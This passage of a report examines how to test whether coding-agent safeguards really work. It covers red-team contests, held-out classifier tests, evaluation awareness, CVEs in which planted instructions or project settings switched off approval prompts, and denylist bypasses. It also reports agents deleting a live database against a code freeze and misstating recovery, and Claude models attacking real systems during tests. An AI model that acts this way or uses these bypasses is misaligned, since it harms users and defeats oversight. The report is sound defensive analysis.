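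Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would usually have to guess both. The rates aren't a strict upper bound, though, because they average over beginners and failed experiments, and a skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

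Competition rules can also distort a comparison with and without a safeguard. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 28.8% of submitted attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. The increase probably came from the contest's rules rather than from spotlighting. The contest paid for the shortest successful attack, so people who had found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each success raised the rate.

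### Testing a repaired classifier

Developers who use successful attacks to repair a safeguard have to test the repair on different attacks, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did with their checkers. Anthropic and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier in a two-week trial. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a repository was public.

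Apollo retested the classifier on held-out attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

These figures fit together reasonably well. If the old miss rate is *m*, the new one is

0.5*m* + 0.02(1 − *m*).

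For *m* = 12%, this gives about 7.8%. The reported 7% may be lower because it includes the shared attacks, which Anthropic could prepare for, or because "about half" is rounded. If the original classifier had missed fewer than about 4% of attacks, the same gains and losses would have made it worse. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false positives in this trial, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more harmless actions.

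Because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to the held-out attacks, the improvement on them is good evidence that the repair extends beyond the examples the classifier had seen. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack, because Apollo produced both sets and they may share habits of wording or design, much as tasks from one AgentDojo domain share tool names. The tool-name rule did well on held-out tasks from familiar domains but failed on held-out domains. Held-out attacks may also be fixed in advance, and Anthropic doesn't say whether Apollo revised these after seeing how the repaired classifier responded, as an adaptive attacker would.

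Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate for real use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Once developers have adjusted a safeguard in response to its results on a held-out set, they need new attacks for the next test.

### When the model may not cooperate

Most of these tests cover threats from outside the model. Control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold if the model itself were working against them. LinuxArena was built for such evaluations, and the command-length result matters for them because a monitor that catches staged attacks by their style might miss a model that attacks in a different style.

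A model that recognises a test can also weaken the results of any evaluation that depends on its behaviour. Anthropic (2026) includes this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among the subjects it investigated for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a model recognises a share *s* of test runs and behaves harmlessly in all of them, with or without the safeguard. The measured effect of the safeguard is then

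(1 − *s*)(*H*₀ − *H*₁),

where *H*₀ and *H*₁ are the harm rates when the model doesn't recognise a test. If a safeguard really cuts harmful actions from 12% to 3% and the model recognises half of the runs, the test will show a fall from 6% to 1.5%. The model will look safer than it is, and the safeguard will look half as useful.

The error can also go the other way. If the safeguard's messages make a test easier to recognise, the model will behave better when the safeguard is on, and the safeguard will get credit for preventing harm that it wouldn't prevent in ordinary use. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic reduced evaluation awareness by 60% between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, so developers can lower it, though some remains. Tests that present recorded actions directly to a classifier avoid the agent's side of this problem, because the agent can't change what it has already done.

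## Published vulnerabilities, denylist surveys and incident reports

Benchmarks measure failures that researchers stage. Safeguards also fail in deployed products, and some of these failures appear in vulnerability databases, surveys of settings files or companies' incident reports. One confirmed failure proves that a safeguard can fail, but these records seldom show how often such failures cause harm.

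### What a CVE entry records

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Typically, somebody finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, the vendor fixes it, and an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers publishes a record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology copies the record into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where it may add its own analysis.

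For example, MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) is the official record of a flaw in Claude Code, in the CVE catalogue that the non-profit maintains. GitHub reserved the CVE number on 17 September 2025 and published the record on 3 October, with a severity score and a weakness type from a standard list. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) also gives the affected versions, the version that fixed the flaw and a link to the vendor's advisory.

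The severity score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage could follow. It depends on judgement and on the version of the scoring system. A flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, scores 7.2 in NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* and 9.8 in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708*. The lower score uses a newer version of the system, assumes a more difficult attack and takes into account that nobody had reported one. Rashidi scores a Claude Code flaw at 7.5, while the NVD lists it at 5.3. A buyer who compares products by severity may therefore see differences that come from the scoring method.

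### Checks that came too late, were skipped or could be switched off

The NVD lists the four patched flaws below. GitHub supplied all the scores, which use version 4.0 of the scoring system.

| Type of fault | Product and entry | What could happen | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check came too late | Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | A project's code ran before the user agreed to trust the project | 8.7 (high) | 1.0.111 |
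| Check came too late | Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | Data, including access keys, left the machine before the user agreed to trust the project | 5.3 (medium) | 2.0.65 |
| Action never reached the check | Cursor, CVE-2026-22708 | Some commands ran without being on the allowlist and without approval | 7.2 (high) | 2.3 |
| Check could be switched off | Claude Code, CVE-2026-33068 | A project's own settings turned on a permissive mode and suppressed the trust dialog | 7.7 (high) | 2.1.53 |

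Claude Code's trust dialog asks whether the user trusts a project before the agent starts work there. The first flaw let a project's code run before the user answered, so reading the dialog carefully and refusing gave no protection from that code. The dialog was therefore decorative against a project built to exploit the flaw, though it could still protect the user from anything that waited for an answer.

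NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, published more than three months after the first entry, describes a leak at the same point in the startup process. The earlier fix had stopped one action from running too early, but not this one. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions another Claude Code flaw, CVE-2025-65099, which also let a project's configuration run code before the dialog appeared.

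The Cursor flaw was a failure of complete mediation. In the affected mode, Cursor was supposed to run commands on the allowlist automatically and ask about everything else, but certain commands bypassed both the allowlist check and the approval prompt. According to Liu and colleagues, this happened even when the allowlist was empty and every command should have needed approval, so choosing the entries more carefully could not have helped. AWS's *CVE-2026-9255* (2026) describes a different fault, in the approval prompt itself. Kiro CLI, AWS's command-line agent, did not check where the answer to a prompt came from, so somebody with access to the machine could make the agent run tools without the user's approval. Version 1.28.0 fixed this.

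NVD's *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026) describes the clearest case of outside material switching approval off. Claude Code took its permission mode partly from a settings file inside the project before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. A hostile project's settings could therefore determine how closely Claude Code supervised the agent. The harness applied the setting directly, so the attack didn't require tricking a model. Anderson's 1972 requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof rules out this kind of design.

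A similar flaw in GitHub Copilot did require misleading the model. Liu and colleagues describe how text hidden in source files could lead the agent to change a settings file so that its commands no longer needed approval. They list the flaw as CVE-2025-62222, but other accounts give CVE-2025-53773, so it is harder to trace than the Claude Code flaw. Rashidi checked the second number in the NVD and found a patched command-injection flaw in Copilot and Visual Studio, with a severity of 7.8. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) covers a related flaw in Kiro's code editor, fixed in version 0.11. Planted instructions could make the agent write to files that the editor runs automatically.

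### Denylists that miss other ways of doing the same thing

In these cases the software didn't work as its developers intended, but a denylist can fail even if the harness enforces it exactly as written. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode (an open-source agent). They examined seven things a command can do to a file: read it, write to it, create it, delete it, copy it, change its permissions or change its owner.

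Chen and Lin assumed that a list's author wanted to block an operation if the list blocked at least one way of performing it. They then looked for other ways that the list allowed. A language model read the documentation of each command on a standard Linux system and proposed ways to use it. Software ran each proposal in a sandbox with marked files and checked the result. A command counted as a deletion, for example, only if it made the marked file disappear. The software sent failed proposals back to the model for up to five repairs. The evaluation took three hours and $25 of computing, so a determined attacker could probably afford a similar search.

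Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it had at least one gap. Closing the gap would take an average of 217 more commands for reading files, and between 3 and 98 for each of the other six operations. A list would need about 180 additions on average to close all its gaps, and one list would need 603. These are minimum figures, because the model may have missed some commands and the study left out network access.

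A denylist matches only the wording of a command, so its author has to think of every command that could have the unwanted effect. Hundreds of ordinary programs read files as part of some other job, and an author is unlikely to think of them all. Less widely used commands were more likely to be missing from the lists, but for commands that delete files, popularity made little difference.

Chen and Lin also argue that list writers deliberately leave useful commands off their lists. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. But this comparison adds up the gaps for all seven operations, so a command that can perform more of them has more chances to get past a list, even if no list writer considered it. Nobody asked the list writers why they had left commands out.

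Gaps were common at every level of project popularity and for all three agents. For every operation, at least 44.4% of lists had a gap at each popularity level, and more than 46.2% had one for each agent. The most popular group contained only 11 lists, so its rates are rough.

The 98.6% figure is the share of denylists that count as fragile, meaning they have at least one gap, not the share of harmful commands that get through. It also depends on a guess that each list's author meant to ban every equivalent of a listed command, and someone who banned one command after one accident may not have. Nearly every list could have a gap even though denylists prevented nearly all the harmful effects they faced in HarnessSecurity-Bench, because the attacks in that benchmark didn't search for gaps. An attacker who reads the list first can search for them, and many teams publish the list in the same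 repository as their code.

Chen and Lin call the denylist load-bearing because of approval fatigue and because it lists the actions that should never run.

Vendors' lists can have gaps too. Auto mode uses a built-in list to override broad allow rules. Chen and Lin found that this list omitted at least one command available on all common Linux systems, and they reported the omission to Anthropic. A user who had allowed that command would have bypassed the classifier without knowing it.

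In a July 2026 survey, the security firm Adversa AI found ways past the command filters of ten of eleven open-source agents. The other, Continue, blocked every bypass tested. SC Media summarised the survey in *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

### How often a failure matters

Let *N* be the number of sessions on an affected version, *q* the share that encounter material from somebody trying to use the flaw, and *v* the chance that the attempt works. The expected number of successful attacks is

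*N* × *q* × *v*.

A CVE entry establishes that *v* is above zero for certain versions, but doesn't include *N* or *q*. As an invented example, suppose a flaw works every time, but only one session in a million opens a hostile project. The flaw would cause one successful attack per million sessions. If an agent with broad permissions accidentally destroys something in one session in 10,000, it would cause 100 accidents per million sessions, none of which would require a flaw listed as a CVE.

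Some databases also record or forecast attacks. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) includes an October 2026 forecast of about a 25% chance that anyone will exploit the first Claude Code flaw, higher than for roughly 98% of scored vulnerabilities. The forecast does not estimate what share of users an attack would reach. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* includes a note from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that recorded no known exploitation of the Cursor flaw on the day of publication, which does not rule out attacks that nobody noticed.

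The number of entries is a poor way to compare products. Three of the four flaws in the table are in Claude Code, but Liu and colleagues mention seven in Cursor and three in Claude Code. Counts also rise when researchers examine a product closely and its vendor publishes what they find, so a product that nobody has examined may have no entries.

A known flaw may have no fix. In October 2026, researchers at the startup AIR announced that they had found a way to get data out of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, despite its limits on network connections. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports that the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time and that, according to AIR, Vercel didn't yet know how to fix it. AIR had found no evidence of an attack but couldn't rule one out. An attack would have looked normal in the sandbox's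 own records because the sandbox connected only to an approved server.

### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

A flaw usually gets a vulnerability entry only if the product fails to do what its vendor promised, and vendors decide what to promise. Cursor's allowlist mode was supposed to ask the user before running any command that wasn't on the list, so running one without asking was a defect. Anthropic tells users that a rule naming a program isn't a security boundary around that program. Claude Code therefore still works as documented if an agent finds another way to do what a user's deny rule was meant to prevent.

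Microsoft also warns in the documentation for its code editor, VS Code, that the agent sandbox covers supported processes but not every tool, and that asking the user before edits to sensitive files doesn't guarantee that commands or other tools can't change them. AWS gave Kiro a CVE because Kiro's file-writing tool could change files that run automatically. If a shell command made the same change in VS Code, Microsoft could reasonably call it a known limit. Such warnings help users who read them, but they also mean that two products can expose users to much the same harm while only one has a CVE.

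NVD also has an entry for a product that let a model decide which commands were safe enough to run without approval. The product worked as described, but attackers could mislead the model into classifying a harmful command as safe. By that standard, a mistake by the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode might also count as a vulnerability if an attacker could reliably cause it. Anthropic instead reports such mistakes as a miss rate.

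Security contests have to define in advance which exploits count because they pay for results. Pwn2Own, run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, rewards people who demonstrate previously unknown flaws in widely used products. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) introduced a separate category for coding agents, after a broader AI category the year before. Rashidi quotes its main rules, which required an entry to use something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or repository, to exploit a flaw in the agent during a common coding task. The rules excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary and attacks that worked only in unsafe modes or with permissions turned off.

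All three targets had flaws. One contestant earned $40,000 for a flaw in Codex, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws already reported to the vendor, which the contest calls collisions. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) attributes the weaknesses in all three products to developer tools with too much power and to misplaced trust between agents and users.

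These results are good evidence that safeguards can fail in ordinary use, because contestants couldn't rely on a user who had disabled them. But many people run Claude Code with permission checks off, and the results are not evidence about their sessions. The Zero Day Initiative has kept the same exclusions for its next contest, in Ireland. It also rules out misleading displays, except in permission prompts, so an attack that makes a prompt misrepresent what the user is approving could still win.

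*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) focuses on dangers that arise when every component works as documented. In its main example, three developers had turned off approval for their agents' individual commands because the prompts slowed them down. Their computers held credentials for a live company database, and two of the agents deleted tables from it during debugging.

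The deleted tables were temporary, and the developers who had made them intended to rebuild them, so no important data was lost and the company didn't treat the deletions as an incident. However, nothing in the set-up would have distinguished a temporary table from a vital one. No single product was at fault, so no vendor had anything to patch and there was no basis for a CVE.

Salomon and colleagues propose that companies keep a record of such a combination for as long as it lasts, and call it an agentic posture vulnerability. The record applies if all of these conditions hold:

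- The combination of permissions and settings persists after any one session.
- It affects tasks that the company expects its agents to do.
- An agent can cause a serious effect.
- That effect goes beyond what the agent may do, lacks a required check, or leaves too little evidence for the company to explain it afterwards.

For the database, they suggest giving agents read-only access by default and requiring further authorisation before an agent can delete anything. The company should then retest every affected set-up, because further deletions could still be possible even if none had happened.

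Approval prompts might not have stopped the two deletions, since the developers wanted the tables gone and would probably have agreed. Read-only access would have stopped both, but so far it would have prevented only harmless actions. Its value is in preventing harmful deletions that haven't happened yet, and the example can't show how likely those are. The records behind the example are confidential, and Salomon and colleagues work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents. They acknowledge that they haven't measured how common such combinations are or whether the proposed records reduce harm.

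### Tests that weren't isolated

Companies that test agents also make mistakes about their own safeguards. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real external systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

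Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The people running the tests relied on isolation that didn't exist. A CVE would not normally cover this, because a wrong setting in one company's test environment isn't a product defect that others can patch. The sandboxing software may have been able to isolate the models with the right settings, so an evaluation of it in its intended configuration could have produced an excellent score without revealing the problem.

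The false assumption also affected a second safeguard, the model's own caution. A model that might refuse to attack a real company has less reason to refuse when its instructions describe the company as simulated. The network restriction and the model's caution depended on the same assumption, so both could fail when it was wrong. Multiplying their failure rates would therefore underestimate the risk. If each safeguard fails in 1% of runs, both fail in one run in 10,000 when the failures are independent, but in as many as one in 100 when one mistake causes both.

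The incidents show that the Claude models' judgement couldn't be relied on to replace the missing network restriction. They don't establish how often Claude models would attack real systems in ordinary use, because in the tests the models were asked to do offensive work and told that it was safe. They also don't show what the models would have done with an accurate description of their surroundings. Finding that out would require running the same tasks with only that description changed.

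### A written instruction that an agent ignored

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create and run software in a browser. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent in writing not to make changes without his permission, but the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin described the episode in public posts, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and apologised.

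The agent had told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but a rollback worked. Its statement that it had "panicked" is also weak evidence of what caused the damage, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action without a reliable record of what led to it. A log of commands and database changes is better evidence of what happened, though it may not show why.

One violation shows that the instruction couldn't guarantee compliance, but it may still have reduced the number of unwanted changes. In Dai and Wang's ablation, written rules prevented much of the agent's abnormal behaviour but far from all of it. Nobody reran Lemkin's project without the freeze instruction, and a single session couldn't have given a reliable rate of violations.

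Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. If the separation works as intended, an agent that ignores an instruction during development can't reach the live data. Replit would still have to give some process access to the live database whenever a user releases a new version, and a mistake in that process could destroy the same records.

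## What audit standards and assurance cases accept as evidence

After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, the company promised to separate development databases from live ones. Most customers can't check such a promise because they have no access to the vendor's systems. They rely instead on an auditor's report, a certificate or a written argument that the product is safe. Each depends on rules about what counts as evidence, and some of those rules would let a decorative safeguard pass.

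### Good design and good operation

Accountants developed the oldest of these rules for controls over money, such as a requirement that a second manager approve every large payment. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, separates two properties:

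- **Design effectiveness.** The control would prevent or detect serious errors and fraud if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed.
- **Operating effectiveness.** The control does operate as designed, and the person performing it has that authority and competence.

An approval prompt can be well designed and still fail in practice. A developer who reads every command and refuses the dangerous ones would stop a wrongful branch deletion, so the design is sound. But most of Anthropic's testers weren't attentive enough, and they refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their prompts.

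PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. For an approval prompt, an auditor could, from weakest to strongest:

1. ask developers whether they read the prompts (inquiry)
2. watch some of them work (observation)
3. read the log of approvals (inspection of documents)
4. take past prompts and decide each one afresh (re-performance).

Inquiry alone isn't enough to show that a control works. Even re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the check, can mislead when danger is rare. Suppose one approval prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the auditor rechecks 25. The chance that the sample includes a dangerous prompt is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%, so the auditor will almost certainly agree with every approval, whether or not the developer read the prompts. Planting dangerous commands avoids this problem, but PCAOB's ranking doesn't require it.

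Other parts of the standard suit AI agents well. An auditor needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working, just as one successful attack shows more than hundreds of failed ones. Auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them. A weakness can be severe before it has caused any loss, because severity depends on what could reasonably happen. Salomon and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the agents that deleted database tables nobody needed.

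The rule on overlapping controls is harder to apply to agent safeguards. An auditor doesn't have to test redundant controls unless redundancy is itself an objective. If GitHub's branch rule and an action classifier would both stop a deletion, the auditor could test the branch rule, find that it works and leave the classifier untested. That is reasonable for the opinion PCAOB asks for, which covers the company's controls as a whole, but the opinion wouldn't show a buyer that the classifier works.

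Neither property makes a control load-bearing, because a classifier can operate as designed and still block only deletions that the server would have rejected anyway.

### SOC 2 reports

Technology vendors usually offer their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards. A Type 1 report covers the description of the system and the design of its controls, while a Type 2 report also covers whether those controls operated effectively (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017). A vendor could therefore obtain a good Type 1 report with a well-written policy that nobody follows.

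A Type 2 report is much better evidence. According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), it gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls "operated effectively throughout the specified period", along with the tests and their results. But under AICPA's general criteria, the auditor judges the controls by whether they gave reasonable assurance that the vendor met its own commitments and system requirements. If a vendor has promised little about its agent's behaviour, the auditor may have little to test. Vendors' promises similarly affect which flaws receive a CVE.

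A vendor can also choose whether the report covers the controls of the companies it depends on. Accountants call it the carve-out method when the report leaves those controls out. An agent company that rents its model from another developer could therefore have a clean report that doesn't cover the model's own safeguards.

Frequent updates also complicate audit reports. Anthropic moved auto mode's classifier to a new model within months of launch, so a full-year report could cover two classifiers with different miss rates. In financial audits, the PCAOB lets an auditor rely on a new control only after it has operated long enough to test.

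All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a compliance automation startup, of fabricating SOC 2 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. Delve disputes the claims and, according to Inc., attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard templates. AICPA states in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it doesn't name. The accusations remain unproven, but they illustrate why a buyer should read the tests in a report and find out who performed them.

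### Examine, interview and test

The current revision of SP 800-53A, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to assessing security controls (NIST, 2022), gives assessors three methods. NIST defines examining as inspecting, studying or observing something, such as a policy or a settings file. Interviewing means holding discussions with people in the organisation to understand a control or locate evidence about it. NIST's glossary entry *Test* defines testing as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with what the assessor expected.

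Claude Code's limits on file locations are an example of what each method might find. They were decorative in HarnessSecurity-Bench, probably because the attacks used helper scripts that the limits didn't cover. The example assumes that this explanation is right.

| Method | What the assessor does | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads the settings file | The limits are on |
| Interview | Asks the administrator | The administrator relies on the limits |
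| Test, direct route | Has the agent use its file-editing tool on a forbidden folder | The harness blocks the edit |
| Test, indirect route | Has the agent run a script that writes to the same folder | The file changes |

Only the last test would reveal the problem. Documents and interviews mostly record what people believe about a safeguard, and in security theater that belief is wrong. A test can also miss the problem if the assessor expects the safeguard to do only what its developer thought of.

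NIST leaves assessors a lot of freedom. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the three methods for companies that hold sensitive government data. For example, to check whether an organisation restricts its most powerful accounts to the right people, an assessor may examine account lists and system records, interview administrators, or test the mechanism that enforces the restriction. There is no minimum number of methods, so an assessor could reach a finding without testing anything. But an assessor who can't get enough information may record the requirement as "other than satisfied", so a company doesn't pass merely because nobody found a fault.

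Under NIST's current guide, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), assessors should determine how far controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. When NIST released a draft of the guide, it wrote that assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits". Of the three criteria, producing the desired outcome is closest to what makes a safeguard load-bearing. An assessor could measure it by running the agent with the safeguard on and off, but the guide's definition of a test doesn't require that comparison.

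### What AI rules and schemes require

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside this category. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Both articles require results, though the Act leaves the thresholds largely to the provider. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. It mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output but sets no minimum share of bad decisions that the overseer must catch.

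Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately evaluate them and conduct adversarial tests. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for safety measures robust enough to withstand attack. It too specifies a result without setting a numerical threshold, and it concerns the model more than the harness that another company may build around it.

Under the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards, a developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release and then justifies the conclusion. A developer couldn't satisfy these steps just by showing that a safeguard exists. But the principles are voluntary, and they were written to address people misusing a model, so they don't directly cover an agent that deletes the wrong branch by accident.

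In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information about securing AI agents, and the following month it started an initiative on standards for them. Neither step required developers to provide any evidence.

AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for agents, requires companies both to have certain controls, such as restrictions on unsafe tool calls, and to have outside experts test the agent at regular intervals. These tests should produce results, and a certificate is most useful to a buyer who can also see them, since two certified agents may have very different failure rates.

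### Assurance cases

A company that wants to go beyond a checklist can write an assurance case, which organises evidence into an argument that a claim about a system is true. If the claim is that the system is acceptably safe, engineers call the document a safety case. In the assessments that Ross and Pillitteri describe, the claim is only that the organisation complies with the requirements, so a sound assurance case need not show that anyone is safer.

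A small case for the branch example might have four parts:

- **Claim.** The agent will not delete a colleague's remote branch.
- **Argument.** The agent's account has no right to delete those branches, and every deletion has to pass through the server, which checks the account.
- **Evidence.** The server's settings show the restriction, and the server refused test deletions that the team sent by each route it knew of.
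- **Doubts.** The agent might find an administrator's credentials on the developer's machine, or somebody might relax the restriction to finish an urgent job.

Engineers call such doubts defeaters because any of them, if correct, could make the claim false even if all the evidence were accurate. The team has to answer each one or weaken the claim. Here it could keep administrators' credentials off the machine and have software check the restriction every day. Mutation scores can help with the second doubt, since they estimate whether the team's tests would detect a missing restriction.

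Joshua Clymer and colleagues published a fuller example in 2025. They imagined a developer whose model could help people cause serious harm, and whose safeguards try to prevent that help. The argument proceeds in steps:

1. The developer sets a level of risk that it considers acceptable.
2. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how much effort this takes.
3. A mathematical model of "uplift", the extra ability that the AI gives to people who want to cause harm, uses that effort to estimate how many of them the safeguards would put off.
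4. The developer compares the estimated risk with the acceptable level.
5. Testing continues after release. If the safeguards become easier to defeat, the estimate rises and the developer has to respond before the risk becomes unacceptable.

This example estimates the safeguard's effect by comparing what happens with it to what would happen without it, which a SOC 2 report doesn't do. The third step is the weakest because testers can measure how long it takes to defeat a safeguard, but not how soon real attackers would give up. If the developer assumes that 50% of attackers will persist and 90% do, successful misuse could be 1.8 times the estimate. The case also concerns deliberate misuse. A case for overeager agents would have to replace attackers' effort with the rate of harmful actions in ordinary tasks.

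Critics say assurance cases encourage their writers to look for favourable evidence. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that someone asked to show that a system is safe tends to find support for that conclusion, and should instead be asked to look for ways it is unsafe.

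Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on assurance methods, reply that a good case includes this search. Its writers look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they resolved each one. That answers the objection only if somebody has a reason to find inconvenient ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired checkers had a perfect score until the researchers tried a new kind of damage, and a company could have honestly based an assurance case on that score. Outside reviewers and held-out attacks make that mistake less likely, because the people who built the safeguard don't choose which doubts to test.

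### A result belongs to its conditions

Many safety claims are open to doubt because the safeguard may have been tested against the wrong user or attacker. *AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that developers make a category error when they test a safeguard against a fixed adversary and report that it passed. According to the paper, a safeguard is a property of the relationship between models, agents and environments, not of a model alone. Each safeguard has an "embedded population assumption", which is the kind of agent and environment its designers calibrated it for.

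The paper concludes that current safeguards are calibrated for humans and that AI agents violate this assumption. For example, some safeguards work by causing inconvenience. A form with several steps may discourage a person in a hurry, but an agent can fill it in hundreds of times. After a refusal, an agent may also try other routes more persistently than most employees would.

The argument is right about whether a safeguard is load-bearing, because that always depends on what the agent would do without it. Its claim that agents *categorically* violate the assumption seems too strong if applied to every kind of safeguard. GitHub can refuse to delete a protected branch whether a person or a program sends the request, and LEANGUARD's proof holds for any agent whose actions all pass through the gate. Such safeguards still have embedded assumptions, mostly about permissions and routes, but an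 engineer can check these without predicting the agent's behaviour.

A pass reported without its test conditions is nearly useless for safeguards that depend on judgement or on how long an attacker keeps trying. A report has to name the model that the agent used and give at least the following conditions.

| Condition | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Version | Before version 1.0.111, Claude Code could run a project's code before the user answered the trust dialog |
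| Settings | Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a test with the sandbox on doesn't describe a default installation |
| Tasks | Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's set and 70.3% of those that reached it in AmPermBench |
| Attacker | PIGuard stopped every fixed attack in one test, but adaptive attacks on a different model succeeded 71% of the time |

The report should also give the harm rate without the safeguard, so that readers can tell whether a low harm rate is due to the safeguard or to a cautious model.

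### What developers publish

Few developers publish enough to fill in such a table. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) gathered information that was public by the end of 2025 on 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They recorded 45 facts about each agent, eight of them about safety and evaluation, and asked the developers for corrections.

No information was found for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Agents for business workflows had the most gaps (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23. Developers disclosed more about what their products could do than about safety, an imbalance that the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* also emphasises. According to the AI Agent Index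 website, developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Compliance documents were much more common than published internal safety results, which only five of the 30 agents had. Only five agents lacked a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2. If the other 25 each had at least one, at least 20 agents had a compliance standard but no published internal safety results.

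HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents for sales and marketing, is typical. HubSpot lists SOC 2 among its certifications and reports that an outside firm ran a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system. But Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test, so a customer can't learn what the testers tried or whether they succeeded.

A developer with an empty entry may still have done testing. The researchers used only public material and didn't test the agents themselves, and the developers of only four of the 30 agents gave substantive comments. Some companies may share results privately with large customers. The Index also excludes agents that can only write code, and it predates the classifier results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, so disclosure about coding agents has probably improved.

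A full set of entries doesn't prove that the safeguards work, either. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but its limits on file locations made no difference to harm in HarnessSecurity-Bench. Disclosure did help outsiders know which safeguards to test.

### Who should see the attacks

Some companies withhold test details because publishing them would help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold a working attack on an unpatched product from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor.

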